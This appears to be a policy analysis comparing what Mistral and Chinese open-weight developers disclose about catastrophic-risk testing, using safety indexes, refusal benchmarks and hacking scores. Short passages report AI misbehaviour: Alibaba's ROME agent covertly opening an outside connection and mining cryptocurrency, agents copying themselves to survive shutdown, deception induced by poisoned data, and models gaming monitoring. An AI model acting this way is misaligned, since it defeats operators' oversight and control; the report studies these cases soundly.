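In late 2026 the marginal-risk argument is stronger for Amazon than for Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger open model, had been available for almost four weeks when Amazon released Ergo. Moonshot could not make the same argument when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, because that model took the lead among open models. Chinese companies now make the strongest open models, so a Western developer that stays silent may have less to report. Its silence would then be weak evidence of why Moonshot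 or Z.ai kept quiet.

### What leading open developers disclosed in mid-2025

In July 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, an American safety nonprofit, reviewed the disclosures of three leading developers, including both Chinese and Western ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) introduces their software for measuring how much more dangerous an open model becomes once someone removes its safeguards, and uses the review to show why developers needed it.

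| Developer | What it had disclosed by July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta (US) | Said it had evaluated Llama models for CBRN threats, but gave neither methods nor results |
| Alibaba (China) | A brief safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5, covering crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek (China) | No safety evaluations for R1 or its other models |

To the researchers' knowledge, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested its model with the safeguards removed, which is a serious omission for an open-weight release.

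These documents disclose almost nothing about what any of the models could do for an attacker, whichever country the model came from. That supports the view that sparse reporting is common among open developers. But Meta did say that it had tested for catastrophic misuse, while Alibaba's four topics are mostly content safety. Meta also had a safety framework, so the survey does not fit well with the view that sparse reporting is typical of developers without one, unless Meta's results are missing because it had no duty to publish them.

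The survey is also small and old. It covers three developers, only one of them Western, in a few paragraphs of background. DeepSeek has published more since then. Stanford HAI notes that a later, peer-reviewed report on R1 included a 12-page safety report. DeepSeek published this more than a year before it had a framework, so some safety reporting evidently happens without one, in this case alongside publication in a scientific journal.

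### Where the explanation can be tested

If frameworks lead to reporting, non-Chinese open developers without a framework should disclose as little about catastrophic risk in their technical reports as Chinese developers do. Open developers with a framework should disclose more, wherever they are. Their documents should describe tests for the dangers they have named, preferably on versions of the model without safeguards, and explain how the results affected the decision to release the weights.

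The other explanations lead to somewhat different expectations. If price competition were the whole explanation, even open developers with frameworks would not report catastrophic risks, because their customers are no more interested in pathogens than other developers' customers are. If capability determined reporting, developers would report more as their models improved, with or without a framework, as seems to have happened at Z.ai.

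DeepSeek's next flagship model will be an unusually clean test, because the company is still Chinese and still releases its weights, but has had a risk policy since 3 December. If the lack of a framework explains the missing results, the model should come with the results on cyberattacks and biological risks that DeepSeek's earlier technical reports lacked. Another release without them would suggest that the policy had changed little, or that something other than the lack of a framework had been keeping the results private.

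## Whether Mistral reports as little as the Chinese developers

In mid-2026 Mistral published no more about catastrophic risk than DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai did. This supports the view that open developers without a safety framework are typically silent on the subject. If the silence were distinctive to Chinese developers, Mistral, a French company that gives away its flagship model, should have published more.

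The best evidence is the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in which Mistral scored 0.33 on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), the lowest of nine companies. DeepSeek scored 0.47, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and Z.ai 0.88. Anthropic came first with 2.66. The institute's staff collected evidence on the companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains.

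Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F for risk assessment, as did Alibaba and Z.ai, so Mistral's last place overall doesn't mean that it reports less about severe risks than DeepSeek. The letter grades of Mistral and DeepSeek differ only in current harms, where DeepSeek got a D- and Mistral an F. Their overall scores differ by 0.14, which adds up to 0.84 of a grade point across the six domains, slightly more than the step from an F to a D-.

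### What the four companies published about severe risks

For each company the institute's staff took one flagship model and looked for published tests of particular dangers. This is what they recorded:

| Danger | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek V4 | Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | Z.ai GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Released the same version it had tested; no details of the tests |
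| Cyberattacks | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 43.2% on CyberGym, not connected to risk |
| Automated AI research | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scheming and other misalignment | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A company could do better than this without matching Anthropic. The F went to companies that had given the reviewers almost nothing to grade, while Elon Musk's xAI got a D- for risk assessment. xAI had published results for Grok 4.1 on laboratory troubleshooting, genetic cloning, dual-use chemistry, hacking and deception, but it ran no tests on automated AI research and never stated how dangerous it judged the model to be. One reviewer complained of "gaping holes".

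The Future of Life Institute also checked whether each developer had tested a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests, had outsiders test the model before release, and paid people who found ways around its safeguards. It found no evidence of any of these at Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Z.ai, however, confirmed in the institute's survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, whereas Mistral may have hired testers without disclosing it.

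The Alibaba column is a poor match for the others, because Alibaba releases smaller Qwen models but not the weights of Qwen 3.5 Max. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the full weights of their flagships, without safeguards designed to survive modification. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between one French model and two Chinese ones.

The table also leaves out one real disclosure from the Chinese side. While training an experimental agent called ROME, Alibaba's researchers found that it had probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The company's firewall caught the activity, and the researchers described it in a paper. The paper covers a loss-of-control incident, though it concerns a research model and was published separately from the flagship model's documentation.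 Reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open about misalignment than its peers. The institute lists a different kind of incident for Mistral. Hackers stole about 450 of its code repositories, and Mistral confirmed a breach.

Mistral had also promised more than DeepSeek and Alibaba. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, which they did not, and it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As a company based in a G7 country, it could have filed a report on its risk practices under the G7's Hiroshima process, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, but it didn't. The three Chinese companies didn't file one either, but the institute notes that they are not based in a G7 country.

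### How much weight the index can bear

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the risks it grades companies on, and two of its ten indicators for information sharing reward cooperation with the institute itself. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether the company endorsed a statement the institute promotes, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed that statement. Z.ai received a D for information sharing and Mistral received a D-, and these two indicators may explain part of the difference.

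They don't affect the table above. Whether Mistral published a test of how useful Large 3 would be to someone making a bioweapon is a question of fact, and anyone who found such a test could correct the institute. The institute's staff could have missed something, such as a research paper, that was published in an unexpected place, but they would have had to do so for four separate dangers.

Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so their F grades for risk assessment are based only on public documents. This matters little here, since the question is what they published.

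A more serious problem is that the companies were at different levels of capability. The institute chose companies partly from a public ranking of models, but it also wanted at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was the only European company and may have been included for that reason. DeepSeek had no model at the top-ten frontier when the institute made its selection in April, but the institute kept it in for one more edition. The tested version of Mistral Large 3 dates from December 2025, months before DeepSeek V4. Mistral therefore had a better excuse, on grounds of marginal risk, for saying little about Large 3 than DeepSeek had for V4, though it published no score to support this.

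### Where the companies do differ

The four companies look alike on severe risks, but not on tests of refusals and content safety. The institute gathered these results in May 2026 from benchmarks that others maintain. Some are for slightly newer Chinese models than those in the first table.

| Test | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3.6 Max (preview) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (1 is safest) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
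| AIR-Bench: share of prohibited requests refused | 40% | 78% | 94% | 86% |
| Hazardous virology questions answered | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

HELM Safety, from Stanford, covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. AIR-Bench consists of 5,694 requests, in 314 categories, that would break government regulations or company policies. The virology questions come from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Experts selected them as questions a model should refuse, because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. The institute calls the virology score a refusal rate but treats lower scores as better, so a score of 100 evidently means the model refused nothing.

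GLM-5.1 refused 94% of the prohibited requests on AIR-Bench but almost none of the dangerous virology questions. A developer could truthfully publish the first figure as a safety result, and readers would not learn how the model handles questions about pathogens. Closed models can have the same weakness. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.5% of the virology questions, although Google has a safety framework and tests for biological risk.

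These results are roughly what we would expect if Chinese regulation affected how models behave. Chinese developers must pass content checks before opening a chatbot to the public, and all three Chinese models did much better than Mistral's on the two broad tests. The advantage disappears on virology, which the compulsory checks don't cover. But the results don't show that regulation explains the missing reports, because Mistral's reports lack the same material even though it isn't subject to those rules.

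In May 2025, the security company Enkrypt AI had already reported that Pixtral, a family of Mistral models that handle images as well as text, gave dangerous answers about CBRN weapons far more readily than GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Enkrypt sells safety products, so it gains when customers worry about their models. Its tests measured what Pixtral would say under adversarial prompting, so they don't show how useful the answers would have been to someone with a laboratory.

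### Stanford's count of what Mistral disclosed

A second group of assessors, at Stanford, reached a similar result by another method. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on yes-or-no questions about what they have disclosed, with one point for each yes. Mistral scored 18 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 55 in 2024. Stanford revised the questions between those editions, so the fall overstates the change in Mistral's behaviour by an unknown amount.

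Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* covers Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, and gives the evidence behind each point. Mistral scored zero on listing the risks it considered during development, publishing risk tests at release, naming outside evaluators, and setting thresholds at which a risk would delay or block a release.

These standards were low. The assessors' example of an answer that would earn the point for risk tests is a set of scores on HarmBench, a public benchmark that measures how often harmful requests succeed. The scores include an invented success rate of 0.12 for requests about bioweapons. A company could therefore earn the point by reporting something close to a refusal rate, without testing its model for dangerous capabilities.

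A developer could earn some of the points by saying that it had done nothing. Stanford CRFM would have credited Mistral for stating that no outsider had evaluated the model before release, that it had no contracts for risk testing, or that it used no explicit thresholds. Three sentences on a web page would have been enough. Mistral's zeros therefore show only that the company hadn't said whether it did these things.

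Mistral came closest with its moderation service, a separate model that detects harmful text in nine categories, including hate, harassment and unqualified advice. The assessors declined to count those categories as risks Mistral had considered when building Medium 3. They also quoted Mistral's commitment to test its models regularly for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material. Both the categories and the commitment concern content safety, and would look typical of Chinese priorities if a Chinese company had published them.

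Like the Chinese developers, Mistral reports more about performance than about risk. At launch it published 14 benchmark results for Medium 3, covering coding, mathematics, science, long documents and images, and the results of human comparisons with five rival models. Stanford CRFM gave Mistral the point for evaluating capabilities.

Mistral reported neither catastrophic risks for Medium 3 nor the technical detail that Chinese developers typically publish. It did not give the model's size, its architecture or the computing power used to train it, and it says on its help pages, "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

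The reason may be that Medium 3 was not an open-weight model. Mistral's terms of service call its weights "highly confidential", and Mistral earned a point for describing how it protects them from theft. Stanford's zeros are therefore weaker evidence about open-weight developers than they first appear. Together with the Future of Life Institute's sheets, though, they suggest that openness is not why Mistral reports so little, because two groups of assessors found the same gap in reporting for a closed model from May 2025 and an open one from December.

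### Mistral Large 4

Mistral has since released a much stronger model, Large 4. According to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026), the model has a trillion parameters, and Mistral opened a preview in early October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. In its announcement, Mistral called it the best open-weight model for coding and described it as "Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders".

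This time Mistral did publish a safety figure. Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, across the relevant prompts in three public benchmarks (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). Mistral ran the same prompts on other open models:

| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
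| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

This looks like a large improvement on Large 3, which refused only 21% of requests in the part of AIR-Bench that includes cybersecurity, but the prompts were different, and refusal rates depend heavily on them. Earlier in 2026, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received. Z.ai may have trained the newer model to refuse more often, or a model may refuse an obviously criminal request but do the same work when someone presents it as a technical task.

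Even if the 96.6% figure is accurate, the model fails to refuse about one malicious request in 29. If each request had the same independent chance of getting through, someone who made 20 would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one answer. Real requests aren't independent, but attackers learn from failures and rephrase, which improves their odds.

For an open-weight model these calculations hardly matter, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing. Mistral can't treat modification as an unlikely abuse, because it is one of the model's selling points. The company wants customers to "own, customize, and control" their AI. In a testimonial on the same page, the consultancy Booz Allen praises the freedom to tailor the model to its missions.

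Mistral did publish a figure that comes closer to measuring a dangerous capability, but it did so to advertise the model. Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce, confirm and fix software vulnerabilities. All of these skills except fixing are also useful to an attacker. Mistral presented the result as proof of defensive skill and added that the model handles such work "without unnecessary refusals". The Future of Life Institute's staff noticed that Z.ai's report on GLM-5 used a hacking benchmark in the same way.

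A dangerous-capability evaluation would have needed some further steps. Mistral would have had to:

1. train a version of Large 4 that doesn't refuse;
2. give that version offensive tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network;
3. compare its results with those of the strongest model people could already download;
4. state what result would have led it to keep the weights back.

On Mistral's own chart, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57% on the Cyber Index, ahead of Large 4. Since DeepSeek's model is also open-weight, Mistral could have argued that an attacker had no reason to switch to Large 4. Instead, it used the chart to show customers how its model compared with others.

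The timing of such a test also matters. Mistral kept training the model for three weeks after the preview opened, and its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. An evaluation of the preview would have understated the capabilities of the model Mistral eventually released.

Z.ai had handled GLM-5.3 in a similar way two months earlier. Both companies showed a model to selected partners before publishing its weights, and both had security specialists try it out. Z.ai explained the delay by the model's hacking ability and described the work as a safety evaluation. Mistral said that it had used the time to act on feedback and improve the model, and that security vendors had tested its strengths in reproducing and patching vulnerabilities. The two sets of tests may have been much alike, but by the autumn of 2026 the Chinese company had been more forthcoming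 about cyber risk, because it had told the public that its model could be dangerous.

The 96.6% figure covers only cyber requests, so it is no evidence either way about biology. For help with biological and chemical weapons, the comparison between Mistral and the Chinese developers is still based mainly on Large 3, for which the Future of Life Institute found no published test.

### What Mistral's leaders say about catastrophic risk

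Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has explained his position more openly than the heads of most Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute collected his statements. In a 2024 interview with the investor Elad Gil, he called the debate on existential risk, including the claim that language models could help produce bioweapons, "ill defined" and said it had "little scientific evidence" behind it. The same year, Business Insider reported him saying that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as an atheist, he didn't believe in it.

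Mensch's view had not softened by February 2026, when Le Monde reported that he thought warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He thinks the biggest danger in the near future is AI's influence on how people think and vote. He also thinks some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win regulations that would protect their market position and shut out smaller competitors.

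The argument about motives is partly persuasive, since compliance costs burden a small company more than a large one. But it doesn't show whether the risks exist, and his remark about bioweapons is harder to defend now. In 2024 a sceptic could fairly point to a lack of evidence. By mid-2026 Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 needed strong protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta could not rule out that its Muse Spark model would substantially help an attacker if released without safeguards. Someone who still doubts such findings could run similar tests on their own model and publish the results.

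Mensch has also argued that responsibility lies with the user. Defence work brings in 10–15% of Mistral's revenue, and when asked about military uses he said, "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business." He accepted that Mistral remains responsible for choosing whom it works with. That answer makes sense for a contract with the French armed forces, but much less for weights on a public website, where Mistral doesn't choose who downloads them.

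The institute's reviewers judged Mistral the most dismissive of all nine companies. By contrast, Peng Zhang of Z.ai signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and the company's chief scientist has acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. Alibaba's leaders seldom mention existential risks.

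Nothing suggests that the French government told Mistral to keep quiet. Mensch openly says he thinks the risks are exaggerated, which would be reason enough not to pay for a framework or a biology test. That makes Mistral a good counterexample to the claim that only Chinese companies leave catastrophic risks out of their reports. It is much weaker evidence about open developers in general, because a different chief executive might have published the tests at the same company with the same business model.

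## What Chinese technical reports say about risk

Mistral's record shows that non-Chinese developers can also leave catastrophic risk out of their reports. The newest documents from DeepSeek and Z.ai have no section on content safety either, so they don't show a distinctively Chinese focus. If the country's content rules had shaped them, they would cover pornography, discrimination and politics where an American system card covers pathogens and hacking. Hacking is the only severe risk on which Chinese developers now publish numbers, and they usually do so to show how good a model is.

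### The newest flagship documents

| Model | Weights | Safety material from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Open | No safety section in the technical report |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Open | No safety section on the model card; three hacking scores |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | An in-house hacking score, and a statement that Moonshot removed hacking material from training |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed (smaller Qwen models are open) | No tests for severe risks as of June 2026; a separate family of moderation models |

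A fifth developer, MiniMax, offers the weights of M3, a 428-billion-parameter model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report of a rival open model, uses M3 for comparison. The Future of Life Institute's July index covered neither MiniMax nor Moonshot, so its inventory of published risk tests has no entry for either.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is typical of Chinese technical reports in how much detail it gives about engineering. It describes two models, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, in chapters on architecture, computing infrastructure, pre-training and post-training. The table of contents has headings for Chinese writing, search, white-collar work and coding agents, but none for safety. "Sandbox Infrastructure for Agentic AI", which could be mistaken for a section on containment measures, is listed under training infrastructure.

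DeepSeek estimates that the larger V4 model trails the best closed models on reasoning benchmarks by "approximately 3 to 6 months". This estimate would be useful to a risk assessor, and a developer could begin a marginal-risk argument with it, but DeepSeek uses it to describe the model's progress.

DeepSeek has published much more than this before. It released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. That July, FAR.AI's researchers recorded no safety evaluations for it. In September, *Nature* published a paper on R1, along with the 12-page safety report that Stanford HAI noted. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the R1 paper illustrates two dangers. Better reasoning makes misuse "more practically feasible" if users can still bypass a model's safeguards with prompts, and further training by others can weaken those safeguards.

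Both points concern misuse of open weights, so R1's safety material went beyond offensive content. But that material appeared eight months after the weights became public, too late to affect the release. A journal can hold a paper back until its authors answer the reviewers' questions. Nobody could hold back the V4 report in this way, which may be why the later, more capable model came with less safety material.

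DeepSeek (2026) announced its newest open model, V4.1-Flash, in September 2026 under the heading "More intelligence, less cost" and described the model's architecture, memory use and prices. DeepSeek posted the weights under an MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Some of the clearest figures on how well DeepSeek's models hack come from its competitors. Z.ai measured an August version of V4 Pro at 83.3% on CyberGym, and Moonshot measured V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

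### Turning a CyberGym score into a risk assessment

*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report from February, includes results that are relevant to risk but are not risk assessments. Its introduction leads with eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and agent work. In one, GLM-5 ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year and finished with $4,432 in the bank. Another such result is the model's CyberGym score of 43.2%.

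The model card, *GLM 5*, describes the test set-up. Z.ai ran GLM-5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with no web access. The model had one attempt of up to 250 minutes at each of 1,507 tasks, and succeeded on about 650.

This is not enough information to tell how much GLM-5 would help an attacker. A joint framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, published by Tse and colleagues in November 2026, describes what else is needed. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai.

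The framework calls for a worst-case test. A developer of a closed model can assess the system it will run, with its filters and monitoring. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want the developer to measure what a well-resourced group could do with the weights after further training. Z.ai would have had to train GLM-5 to accept every hacking request, train it on similar tasks, and then rerun the benchmark. The rerun would have needed to allow unlimited time and several attempts, since an attacker can work slowly and try repeatedly.

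GLM-5 scored 43.2% in February. Six months later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, but Z.ai had removed the time limit and let the model write four times as much per response. Some of the rise may therefore come from the easier conditions, and GLM-5 may have been more capable than its score suggested.

A risk assessment would also need a test of what comes after finding a flaw. An attacker has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses it to get into a system. CyberGym tests for the first skill, and the strongest models now score almost the same on it. Z.ai's newer model card, *GLM-5.3*, has results on a second benchmark, ExploitGym, that separates them:

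| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 293 |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored modestly higher than GLM-5.2 and slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved more than three times as many exploitation tasks as GLM-5.2, but fewer than half as many as Sol. A developer that published only the CyberGym results would understate how much more dangerous its new model was than its old one, and overstate the new model's capability relative to closed frontier models.

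The next step is to compare the model with what attackers already have. This would have been awkward for Z.ai in February, because it was advertising GLM-5 as "the new open weights leader" on a general capability index. If GLM-5 also led on hacking, its release gave attackers something new. Z.ai could have argued for release by citing a downloadable model that was better at hacking, if there was one.

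Last, the score has to inform a decision. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model can be released openly right away, a yellow one needs a staged or restricted release, for instance to approved researchers first, and a red one requires suspension. They argue that an open model should enter a higher zone at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because nobody can withdraw an open model or monitor its use. They don't attach a benchmark score to any zone, so a developer would have to choose its own thresholds and defend them.

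With all this in place, the finished assessment could be short. In an example with invented figures, a version of GLM-5 trained for hacking solves 60% of CyberGym and 30 ExploitGym tasks. The best model already available for download solves 55% and 28. Z.ai had decided in January to stage the release of any model that solved more than 80 ExploitGym tasks, so it publishes the weights at once. A reader could disagree with the limit of 80, but would know what Z.ai had measured and why it released the weights.

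### How far Z.ai got with GLM-5.3

Z.ai has since moved some way towards this. Its GLM-5.3 card lists CyberGym and two exploitation benchmarks, with scores for rival models, and states that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Few developers anywhere admit that a dangerous skill surprised them. Z.ai also calls the capability "emergent", but Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so perhaps only the speed was a surprise.

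Tse and colleagues use the two-week delay before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. But the model card has no results from the security partners who evaluated the model during the delay. It doesn't state what the partners tested, whether they tried to remove the safeguards, or what finding would have extended the delay. It also doesn't mention biology. Z.ai asks people who use GLM-5.3 to cite the February report on GLM-5, which can't cover what the company learned in August.

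Modern models often reason at length before they answer, and a model could plan something harmful in that reasoning while its final answer looks innocent. In their framework, Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose whether a model reasons this way, whether safety monitoring covers the reasoning or only the answer, and what risk remains. The GLM-5.3 card only partly meets this request. It explains that users can set reasoning effort to low, high or max, but doesn't mention monitoring.

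The framework was published three months after GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's next flagship will be a better test. It makes recommendations to developers in general, and Z.ai does not promise in it to withhold any of its own models. It is therefore weaker than the frameworks METR counts, in which a company commits to act on its results.

Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of the risks they identify, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse than closed release. That is a defensible reason to leave it out of a document about open weights, but a poor reason for a developer to skip the tests, since a model that evades its operators is dangerous under either kind of release. Their own account of accidents also suggests that open release could make loss of control worse. They warn that when an open model has a flaw, such as an ability to game monitoring,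 the developer can't fix every copy, because each user decides whether to install the update. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a single month.

### Moonshot's weakened model

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closer to a real dangerous-capability evaluation. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, launched the model in October with a chart of 14 coding, science and knowledge-work tests. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported, Moonshot also removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. It then published what the cuts had achieved on its in-house exploit test:

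- a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks;
- the version Moonshot released solved 81%;
- the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

Moonshot thus tested a more dangerous version of its model than the one it released, which Mistral did not report doing for Large 4. It also compared the released model with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which people could already download and which scored 85.7%. Although K3.1 Pro led the open models in general capability, Moonshot could argue that it added little to attackers' hacking ability, because V4.1-Flash was slightly better at hacking by Moonshot's own figures.

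The cuts look less impressive when the released model is compared with K3, because it solves well over twice as many of the exploitation tasks as K3 did. Moonshot also didn't say what score would have led it to withhold the weights, and outsiders can't easily check results from an in-house test.

The cuts may not last. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a large amount of further training, so Moonshot probably made the cuts in that later stage. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the original training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned, and they say models trained on filtered data resist tampering far better than models patched afterwards. Someone with computing power and hacking exercises could try to restore what Moonshot left out, and the 90.5% version gives a rough idea of how much they would gain.

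The episode is also relevant to the claim that Chinese companies are afraid to admit to dangerous capabilities. Constantin notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, so the company had more reason than most to avoid giving Washington further grounds for criticism. Three months later, it still published an 81% score on exploiting real software. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have minded. The summary of *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, mentioned that Moonshot was "deliberately limiting its ability to carry out cyberattacks". However, announcing a danger together with a remedy may be safer for a company than announcing the danger alone.

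### Tests that the developers' documents omit

Some testing for severe risks in China never appears in a developer's technical report, including an evaluation that DeepSeek reportedly carried out in private. The story supports little more than the claim that DeepSeek was thinking about severe risks by September 2025. Even a full account of that evaluation would not have covered V4, which came out the following year.

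State-linked institutes also test models that they didn't build. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tested 15 models and published the results without naming most of the models. Officials can use anonymous results to see how the industry is doing as a group, but the results are of little use to a hospital choosing a model, and they don't publicly embarrass a developer whose model scored badly. If CAICT tells each developer how its own model did, the developers have test results that outsiders can't match to a product.

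The Shanghai AI Laboratory names the models it evaluates and sorts them by whether they cross a yellow line, an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, or a red line, which marks an unacceptable outcome. Its first report, from July 2025, covered seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication and deception.

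The laboratory's biology tests had two parts. One tested whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, a skill that could help someone whose attempts to make a weapon keep failing. The other tested what models knew about biological hazards and whether they declined to share it. The tests therefore measured capability separately from refusals, which the developers rarely do in their own documents.

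For the February 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues chose 13 models. Eight came from Chinese companies, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and two Qwen models. The others were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Google's open model Gemma 3. The researchers updated five of the seven areas:

| Area | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Security puzzles, plus attacks in 32 simulated environments | On the puzzles, models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning |
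| Persuasion | Had ten new models try to shift opinions in dialogue | Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations; a training method cut the shifts by up to 62% |
| Deception | Added small amounts of bad data to a model's training | With 1–5% bad data, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Let agents build up their own memory and tools | Agents picked up unsafe shortcuts, and written reminders gave only superficial protection |
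| Self-replication | Tested whether agents copy themselves to other machines under threat of shutdown | Some models failed dangerously, spreading copies or acting to survive |

In the hacking tests, models often solved a puzzle on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. An attacker who could supply the corrections would get more out of such a model than its benchmark score suggests.

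These tests supplement the developers' reports and cover loss of control, which none of the flagship documents above does, but they are a poor substitute for the developers' own tests. The February edition has no new results on biology or chemistry and includes no DeepSeek model. It covers only models available by 31 January 2026, the month before Z.ai published its GLM-5 report. The researchers also test models that are already released, so their findings come too late to keep an open model's weights from the public.

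The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has also produced a benchmark for frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Chinese developers that wanted to test for these risks could get methods, and probably advice, from researchers in their own country.

### Whether the reports lean towards content safety

Alibaba is the most likely example of a developer whose safety work is mostly about content. Since its brief evaluation of Qwen-2.5, it has released Qwen3Guard, a family of small models that check text written by users or other models. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic models, describes two variants. One labels a finished text safe, unsafe or controversial, assigns a category of harm such as "violent acts", and records whether the model under examination refused. The other checks an answer piece by piece as a model writes it.

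Qwen3Guard is useful to anyone running a chatbot. It does not protect against someone who downloads a Qwen model and runs it without the guard, and it does not measure what the model could help that person do. Mistral's moderation service has the same limits, so on this evidence Alibaba's published safety work emphasizes content moderation about as much as Mistral's does.

Z.ai and Moonshot, by contrast, published figures on hacking with their newest models. Mistral also published a hacking benchmark in October, along with a refusal rate. DeepSeek's V4 report has no safety section. Judging by these documents, Chinese reports are thin in much the same way as Mistral's. One French company is a small sample, but if Chinese regulation had filled the reports with content safety, that would be visible without any comparison.

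This is probably because Chinese developers test content for the regulator and don't have to publish the results. The effect is visible in their models' higher refusal rates on broad tests, but barely in the technical reports.

### Whether missing results mean missing tests

A Chinese company with a public chatbot must have tested it for content safety, whatever its technical report contains. This is a clear case where a lack of published results doesn't reflect a lack of testing. Counting published results, as SemiAnalysis did, would miss all of that work.

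The newest documents suggest that the companies test their models' hacking ability quite a lot. Z.ai ran ExploitGym on its own model and two Chinese rivals, and Moonshot had an in-house exploit test and a second version of K3.1 Pro to run it on. The companies have reason to run these tests, since coding ability sells, a computer can score the tasks automatically, and the results can also be used for marketing. They mostly don't publish any link between the scores and their release decisions.

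Biology is different because neither regulators nor customers ask for the tests, and the tests need human experts. The framework that Z.ai helped to write recommends worst-case tests of dangerous capabilities, but it has no biology result for any GLM model. DeepSeek's private evaluation may have covered biology, and some companies may be withholding results. A lack of published results doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Outsiders found nothing on safety for R1, and two months later 12 pages appeared, although DeepSeek may have run those tests only for the journal. Still, companies have little reason to test for biological risk, and no flagship document shows any sign of results. The most likely explanation is that most of these companies have done little of this testing.

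## Whether other non-Chinese open developers report more

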